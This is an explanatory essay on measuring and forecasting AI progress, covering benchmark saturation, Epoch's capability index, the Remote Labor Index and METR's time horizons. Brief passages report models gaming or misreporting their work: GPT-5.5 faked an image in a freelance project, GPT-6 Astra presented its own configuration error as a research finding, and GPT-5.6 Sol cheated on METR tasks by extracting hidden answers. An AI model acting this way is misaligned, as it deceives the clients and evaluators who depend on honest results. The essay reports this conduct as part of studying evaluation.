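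Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of AI ability and found that progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. A separate straight line for reasoning models fit the data best, rising two to three times as fast as the line for earlier models. Several accelerating curves predicted later results nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The evidence for faster progress was strong, but it left forecasters with a wider choice of curves to extrapolate. The three measures showing faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

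In 2026 the mismatch reversed. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that two indices of general ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in trend at that time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how they balance this skill against low loss. Both indices let models produce as much output as is useful, so gains in this skill can raise scores while loss hardly changes. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers present it only as a hypothesis.

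Ivanov estimated how quickly ability improves at a given loss. He fitted a line that predicts a reasoning model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date, using the 19 downloadable models, which came out between January 2025 and July 2026. For a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. So about half of the progress (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

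Loss still matters in this fit, which accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' own models, and those companies' record suggests that the drift can be much faster. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than three years of drift at Ivanov's rate, if their scores are on the same index, as they appear to be.

This means the Direct Approach's upper bound could be correct but much too high to be useful, because reinforcement learning can make a model transformative long before its writing passes for a person's. It also means that any loss threshold will go out of date. If researchers somehow established that a model trained with 2026 methods would be transformative at a loss of 0.65, a 2028 model would probably be transformative at a higher loss, and they would have to estimate how much higher.

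## Benchmark saturation

Forecasters who can't tell what a given loss means can look at benchmark scores instead. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Forecasters have therefore repeatedly seen AI pass tests that had looked far too hard for it.

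### MMLU, MATH and the forecasts of 2021

MMLU, released in 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions from exams in many subjects. Guessing would score 25%, and experts would score roughly 90%. MATH, released the following year, consists of competition math problems without multiple-choice options, and the best model at the time solved about 7% of them. Its creators noticed that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. At least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

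In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June every year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. Steinhardt thought the forecasters expected too much progress on MATH.

| Test and date | Forecast in 2021 | Best score |
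|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, so their four-year forecast was off by three years. They did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress in recognising actions in videos was somewhat faster than they predicted, and progress in classifying deliberately distorted images was somewhat slower.

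Google announced the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the 2022 question resolved. If the question had resolved a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked much better. Scores on a single benchmark often jump like this, which is a reason to forecast a wide range even when the long-run trend is clear.

The forecasters' ranges were far too narrow. Both the MATH and MMLU results fell in the extreme tails of the combined forecast. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, but that probably wasn't the main problem with MATH. Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, thought afterwards that the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with better software. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026. They gave a 75% chance that the best score that year would be below about 50%, but Minerva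 passed that level four years early.

Some forecasters learned from this. In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June. The MATH result landed at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, set by GPT-4, at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second time. Two results are too few to show that anyone had become well calibrated. In the first stage of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, apparently because many hadn't heard about Minerva. They raised it later in the tournament.

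### What a saturated test leaves unknown

By August 2023, GPT-4 could solve 84% of the MATH problems if it was allowed to run code. Researchers had to write much harder tests, including FrontierMath. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) placed FrontierMath's top tier among the hardest benchmarks and estimated that the most challenging ones were still substantially beyond the best models. Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on that tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. MATH and MMLU are too easy to be useful for measuring such a model.

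A score of 98% on a benchmark gives a lower bound on what a model can do with questions of that kind. That bound can be too high if the questions have leaked into the training data, which Sarma and colleagues say has happened with several widely used tests. Faulty questions can make scores too low, since even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch AI had verified one of the latest benchmarks it reviewed, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge another four.

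The formula that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores shows why a saturated test stops separating models:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The slope α is larger when the questions are similar in difficulty.

Suppose α is 4. A model at the level of the test scores 50%, and a model half a unit better scores 88%. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, the frontier advances half a unit in slightly less than a year. If the weaker model is instead one unit above the level of the test, the two models score 98.2% and 99.8%. The same progress then raises the score by only about 1.5 percentage points, a difference that a few bad questions could hide.

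Saturation also tells forecasters little because most of them expected it. Suppose an observer finds two forecasters equally credible, one who expects transformative AI around 2030 and another around 2050. When a new test comes out, each forecaster predicts when the best model will score 95%.

| When a model scores 95% | Predicted by the 2030 forecaster | Predicted by the 2050 forecaster | Likelihood ratio | Observer's belief in the 2030 forecaster |
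|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| After one to four years | 55% | 75% | 0.73 | 42% |
| Later or never | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |

If the observer learns only that the test saturated within four years, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, and her belief in the earlier date rises from 50% to 53%. Learning when it saturated is about five times as informative on average (0.10 bits instead of 0.02). If saturation took three years, her belief should shift slightly towards the later date, even though AI passed a test it had once failed.

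Forecasters could learn more from the MATH benchmark in June 2022, when the score reached 50% three years earlier than forecast, than from the later scores above 90%. Benchmark results are most informative when someone has recorded in advance how quickly they expect scores to rise.

### Joining the tests together

To track progress beyond the point where a single benchmark saturates, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula above to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both benchmarks. If a mid-range model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 10% on a hard one, the fit can estimate the difference in difficulty, and so how far a model tested only on the easy benchmark is behind one tested only on the hard one.

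The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it doesn't assume that models improve steadily. The capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year.

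Enough time has passed for a rough check of the extrapolations. A year of progress at 0.55 units is about 13 points on the public scale. Adding that to the score of GPT-5, the best model when Ho and colleagues made their forecast in October 2025, gives 163 for October 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The error is less than three months of progress. Epoch AI's newer trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, was closer. It gave 166 to 167 for mid-September to mid-October, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 163 to 172.

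These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021, partly because an average over dozens of tests doesn't jump when one company announces one result. But they also covered a period in which the trend held. Ho and colleagues show that the same method would have underestimated progress if used in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared. The forecast assumes that whatever drives the trend will continue, but Ho and colleagues mention that growth in training compute could slow, or that AI could speed up AI research.

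They also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration. In simulated data with realistic noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months. When the simulated rate hadn't changed, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or 2.6. It would raise a forecaster's probability of an acceleration from 20% to no more than 40%.

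A single overall score can hide differences in a model's capability across domains. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher on software engineering (167). At the recent rate of improvement, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores represents about five months of progress. The software score is probably the better guide for forecasting the automated coder.

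The choice of tests matters too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight. They also expected to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because nearly all models still scored close to zero on them. Forecasters make a similar mistake when they treat a score of 2% as a sign that models will take years to saturate a test.

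The 90% interval for autumn 2026 was about nine points wide, equal to eight months of progress. As with compute and loss, the threshold for transformative AI is much less certain than the trend. At 14 points a year, a model would reach a threshold of 180 one year after GPT-6 Astra, and a threshold of 220 nearly four years after it.

### Tests closer to paid work

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that test scores are weak evidence about economic transformation. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can practise law, because a lawyer's daily work isn't answering exam questions. The tasks that are easiest to score also tend to be the least like the messy parts of professional work. Even when AI can do a job, companies have to find ways to use it and reorganise around it, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

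In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and economic effects, and give several reasons for it. Researchers often design benchmarks to compare new models with older ones rather than with people, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test. None of these reasons implies that AI is improving slowly at real work, and researchers have to test it on real work to find out whether it is.

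The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the judges rate the agent's work at least as good.

When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

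Some of that increase came from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents stronger software tools and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. It also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 cost more to run. The models themselves therefore improved less than their scores did. The results still aren't misleading, because a client would also use the best available tools.

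If success on the Remote Labor Index follows an S-shaped curve, the odds of success should grow at a steady rate. The best agent's odds were 1 to 39 in October 2025, about 1 to 5 in mid-2026 and 1 to 1.4 in November 2026, so they grew by nearly 30% a month in both periods. At that rate, the best agent would reach 90% around September 2027. Three scores under changing conditions are a weak basis for an extrapolation, but forecasters can check it against later scores. A best score still near 50% in late 2027 would be far below what the curve predicts.

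The speed of the increase answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. AI has improved quickly at paid work as well as on exam-like tests, even though progress on the tests could have been a poor guide to progress on the work. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Mantell and Stewart listed as sharing first place on Epoch's index in October, also tied on the Remote Labor Index, at about 21% in Anthropic's table.

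The projects are still easier to hand over to AI than most jobs. Each comes with a written brief and ends with files that a judge can inspect, whereas an employee often has to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and deal with colleagues. If AI scored 90%, it could do most freelance projects of this kind, but we would still not know how much of the rest of the economy it could take over.

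Even for these projects, checking the work remains a problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on earlier models, but the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so researchers who relied on it would have known which model was best, but would have overestimated how close AI was to doing the work.

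### Epoch's trial on its own staff's tasks

Epoch AI ran a test closer to employment, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. It graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. In the October 2026 round that Hong and colleagues describe, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

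A score of 65% doesn't mean AI could take over 65% of the work. Every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who knew the subject had to find the mistake, and this checking takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

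*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for two newer models that roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch would expect of a contractor.

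The 17-point gap suggests that the index leaves out something that matters for work, but it's hard to say how much. The October round had only 11 tasks, so a few results can change the average considerably. Index scores are also uncertain. In the September data, the 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 159 to 165, which is about five months of progress, so two models with the same score could be several months apart.

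The trial also omits some of the progress it was meant to measure. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI fails, no matter how many others it can do. A forecaster should track the number of removed tasks as well as the average score.

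Work-based tests have an important advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index because their maximum score has a practical meaning. A score of 100% on Epoch's rubric means that the organisation could stop giving the task to a person. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as AI reaches that level on more tasks. If they are right, average scores could rise for a long time with little effect on employment, and then many tasks could become automatable within a short period. Someone looking only at economic data might conclude that AI progress had been slow and then suddenly sped up.

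This explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's both fit the slow economic response so far, but they imply different outcomes from here. If missing capability is the main obstacle, companies should hand over tasks soon after AI can do them to the required standard, as Epoch did with its charts. If organisations are the main obstacle, people should still be doing a growing number of tasks that AI can do well enough. Neither the Remote Labor Index nor Epoch's trial measures how long the handover takes across the economy, so forecasting economic transformation would still require separate data on it.

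## METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in human working time, which, unlike a benchmark score, has a meaning outside the test. A model's 50% horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The scale has no maximum, so a forecaster can in principle extend the trend in horizons to tasks that take a person a month or a year.

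### How METR measures it

The tasks are self-contained computer problems that a program can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to do most of them, records how long they take, and calculates the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. These people have about five years of relevant experience but have never seen the project before, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time.

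Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for benchmark scores. For each model, the fit estimates h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

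Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The curve predicts that the model will succeed at about 80% of one-hour tasks and more than a third of 30-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the chance of success varies from task to task. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work without supervision. On tasks they can complete, AI agents are usually several times faster than a person.

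The last step is to plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. In both columns, the first row of the table uses the earlier estimates for the oldest models.

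| Models released | Doubling time, earlier tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has sped up in both columns. The doubling time since 2023 falls by a fifth from the first column to the second, largely because METR changed the tasks. GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on the revised suite, while those of two versions of GPT-4 are 35% and 57% shorter, so measured growth between them is faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

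Estimates for short periods also depend on a few models. In August 2025, Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at around 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. By March 2026, he put the 2025 doubling time at 3.5 months, or about 107 days.

METR released a new suite in November 2026. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

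### Running out of long tasks

METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time, and such tasks ran short as models improved. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound was that high because the suite had too few long tasks to rule out such a long horizon. METR said it would be surprised if the true figure were above 20 hours.

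The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The interval for the next model was wide again. The table uses the revised suite, and its last column converts each interval into months of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

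| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 | 7 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 12 | 16 |

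The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the suite provided very little data on where the model would start to fail.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* called the suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, so the chart had become least precise for the models of greatest interest to forecasters.

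In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR can count such a run as a failure, but that doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task without cheating.

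*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the November suite. The suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, so METR can again place the best models on the scale. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the new open-ended tasks show why. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

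AI models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated the best designs from models a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and it rates those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But these two ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, because nobody knows how many months separate one grade from the next. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

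### How well the numbers hold up

Statisticians inside and outside METR checked the method in 2026. Their results suggest that the doubling time is much more reliable than any single horizon.

METR first found that its own software had been mistakenly penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried about a dozen other reasonable ways to fit the data, and most of them lowered recent horizons further, by up to 35%.

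In one of these experiments, METR counts Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to nine even though its record has improved. The horizon falls because the real model occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubles, to over two hours.

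A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, and its published intervals already account for this.

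They don't allow for errors in the human times. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite, which makes the best models look better than they are. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's true horizon was 25% to 40% shorter than the estimate, but METR puts little weight on the exact figure.

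ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at the same weakness in November and found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, and taking account of those who failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

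This is expected arithmetically, because if every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the whole line on the logarithmic chart sits too high but has the same slope. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler describes a possible error of this kind that the available data can't test. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

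Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs using a spline, a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

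The recent speed-up seems more impressive because it came in the range of time horizons that Fithian finds harder. On METR's revised suite, the best models' time horizon took almost two years to grow from 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) to one hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), doubling every five to six months, mostly in the easier range. It then grew from one hour to 12 in the following year, doubling every three to four months.

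### How long a task would be long enough?

A forecaster who trusts the doubling time still has to choose the horizon at which transformative AI arrives. METR hasn't proposed one, and there's no obvious candidate. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Threshold | Human hours | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months | Wait at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
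| A month of work | 160 | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A year of work | 2,000 | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| A century of work | 200,000 | 12.3 | 44 months | 86 months |

If today's horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, each date in the 3.6-month column moves by a little over four months. Requiring a horizon of a century instead of a month moves it by 37 months. A larger and better set of tasks would reduce the error in today's horizon but not the uncertainty about which horizon to require.

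Learning that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months rather than every seven brings all the dates closer and cuts the spread between the top and bottom rows from 72 months to 37. The spread is still about 180% of the wait for a year-long task. The faster trend is important, but it doesn't help determine which row to use.

METR says an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve messier work than METR's tasks, are in other fields, and are done by people who know the background. The AI Futures Project has to assume its own threshold when it uses the horizon in its model.

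### Whether the trend should bend upward

The waits in the table are based on a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, which would make the line on the logarithmic chart curve upward.

The main argument for this is that an agent's time horizon lengthens as it catches more of its own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an average of one mistake per ten hours of task length, and any mistake it doesn't catch ruins the result. If it catches none, its 50% horizon is about seven hours. If it catches 90% of them, the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99% it is 693 hours. If it caught every mistake, its horizon would have no limit. Greenblatt expects AI to become general enough to keep noticing and repairing its errors, so he thinks that beyond some point each doubling will be easier than the one before.

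The example doesn't prove him right. The agent's horizon doubles each time it halves the share of mistakes it misses. If each halving takes the same number of months, the trend stays exponential. Growth is faster than exponential only if later halvings take less time.

Cotra gives a separate reason to expect a bend. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a month-long project splits fairly well, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If an AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of AIs might be able to make progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself be a two-month task. Even so, a "century-long task" may not be much harder than some much shorter one, in which case the bottom row of the table is misleading.

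By contrast, METR's 2025 analysis found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The post *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, and that they can't keep doing so once the share is large. The November figure shows neither this slowdown nor a further speed-up so far. Its doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, almost exactly the rate since 2024 on METR's first suite and slower than the 89 days on the second. The comparison is loose because the three figures come from different sets of tasks.

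The bend would change the dates a lot. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for a horizon of one year of work falls from 20 months to 16, and for a century of work from 44 to 26. The horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. A forecaster who was sure of this would hardly need to know the threshold, because every possible threshold would be less than three years away.

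Another year of measurements might not show which line is right. After 12 months the horizon would be about 400 hours on the straight line and 580 on the bent one. That is a ratio of 1.4, and METR's intervals often allow for a factor of two in each direction. The average doubling time over that year would be 13% shorter on the bent line, but METR's estimate moved by more than that when it changed its tasks in January 2026.

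### Easily checked tasks and ordinary work

The horizon also varies greatly with the kind of task. In the Redwood Research essay *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that don't require new ideas and whose results an AI can easily check itself. He put this at around 20 times their horizon on METR's suite, when he had expected about four times.

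His explanation is that the AI can write a set of tests and then keep changing its program until it passes them. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests expose them and it keeps trying. He ran agents on two software projects that would each take people three to 30 years of labour, and they completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. On a machine-learning problem where progress depended on finding good ideas, similar agents achieved only a few days' worth, or slightly more than a week's.

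Greenblatt thinks progress on easily checked tasks is already speeding up. If so, this is the first example of such a speedup in a real and fairly broad area of work, and he counts it as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. But he says most AI research isn't easily checked, because experiments are expensive to run and interpreting them takes judgement. In his experience, AI's judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out a plan.

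Greenblatt estimated that horizons on randomly chosen tasks that employees at AI companies give to AI were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. Horizons on easily checked tasks would then be 40 to 60 times longer than on these tasks, a gap equal to about 20 months of growth if horizons double every 3.6 months.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far larger. Naam extrapolated horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave nearly 27 hours, while OpenAI's own central estimate was about 12 minutes.

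These ratios compare company data with the 27 hours, which is an extrapolation and not a METR measurement. Naam discusses a further objection, that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks no one could complete, such as those whose instructions leave out something essential. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, this makes the 80% horizon ten times shorter, while the 50% horizon falls by less than half. Impossible requests, rather than weakness in the models, could therefore explain much of the gap.

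They wouldn't so easily explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. At the current rate, a constant 33-fold gap would put ordinary research about 18 months behind METR's suite. If the gap is growing, so is the delay, and a forecaster can't use METR's doubling time for ordinary research. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but repeated figures of this kind would be more informative about the threshold than another point on METR's chart.

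### A forecast overtaken in seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach on METR's suite by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Because growth might have sped up, she set her median at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

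In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the rise to that level was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. On 5 March she wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if anyone could still measure it. LEAP panel experts' forecasts of the 80% horizon were no more accurate that spring.

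She had good reasons not to rely on a single estimate with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. She also cited agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Even so, the revision may have gone too far. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is at the 80th percentile of the forecast she withdrew and less than twice its median. Reaching 100 hours from there would take almost five more months at the current rate. The new suite has different tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since GPT-6 Astra, so the year may still end closer to her second guess than to her first.

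The same results also changed forecasts of more distant events. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to slightly under 30%. His uncertainty about that question, measured by p(1 − p), increased from 0.13 to about 0.2. He added that his numbers weren't very stable and that he had moved partly back towards later dates within the previous week.

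He and Cotra now disagree by about a year on when AI will contribute more to AI research than people do, which she calls parity. Her median is early 2030 and his is early 2031. Her median for parity across the physical industries that AI depends on is mid-2032. His is late 2034, but his definition also requires parity in warfare.

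## The AI 2027 forecast and the measured speed-up of AI research

METR's time horizon has grown quickly, but nobody knows how long a horizon AI needs before a company can do without human programmers. The AI Futures Project first tried to estimate that threshold. In August 2026 it instead gave most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work at AI companies. Three months later, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by about a year or more.

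### Four revisions in 19 months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) imagined AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. The group later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland told the podcast AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Some news reports nevertheless treated later revisions as retracting a confident prediction. The group corrected these reports in January 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*.

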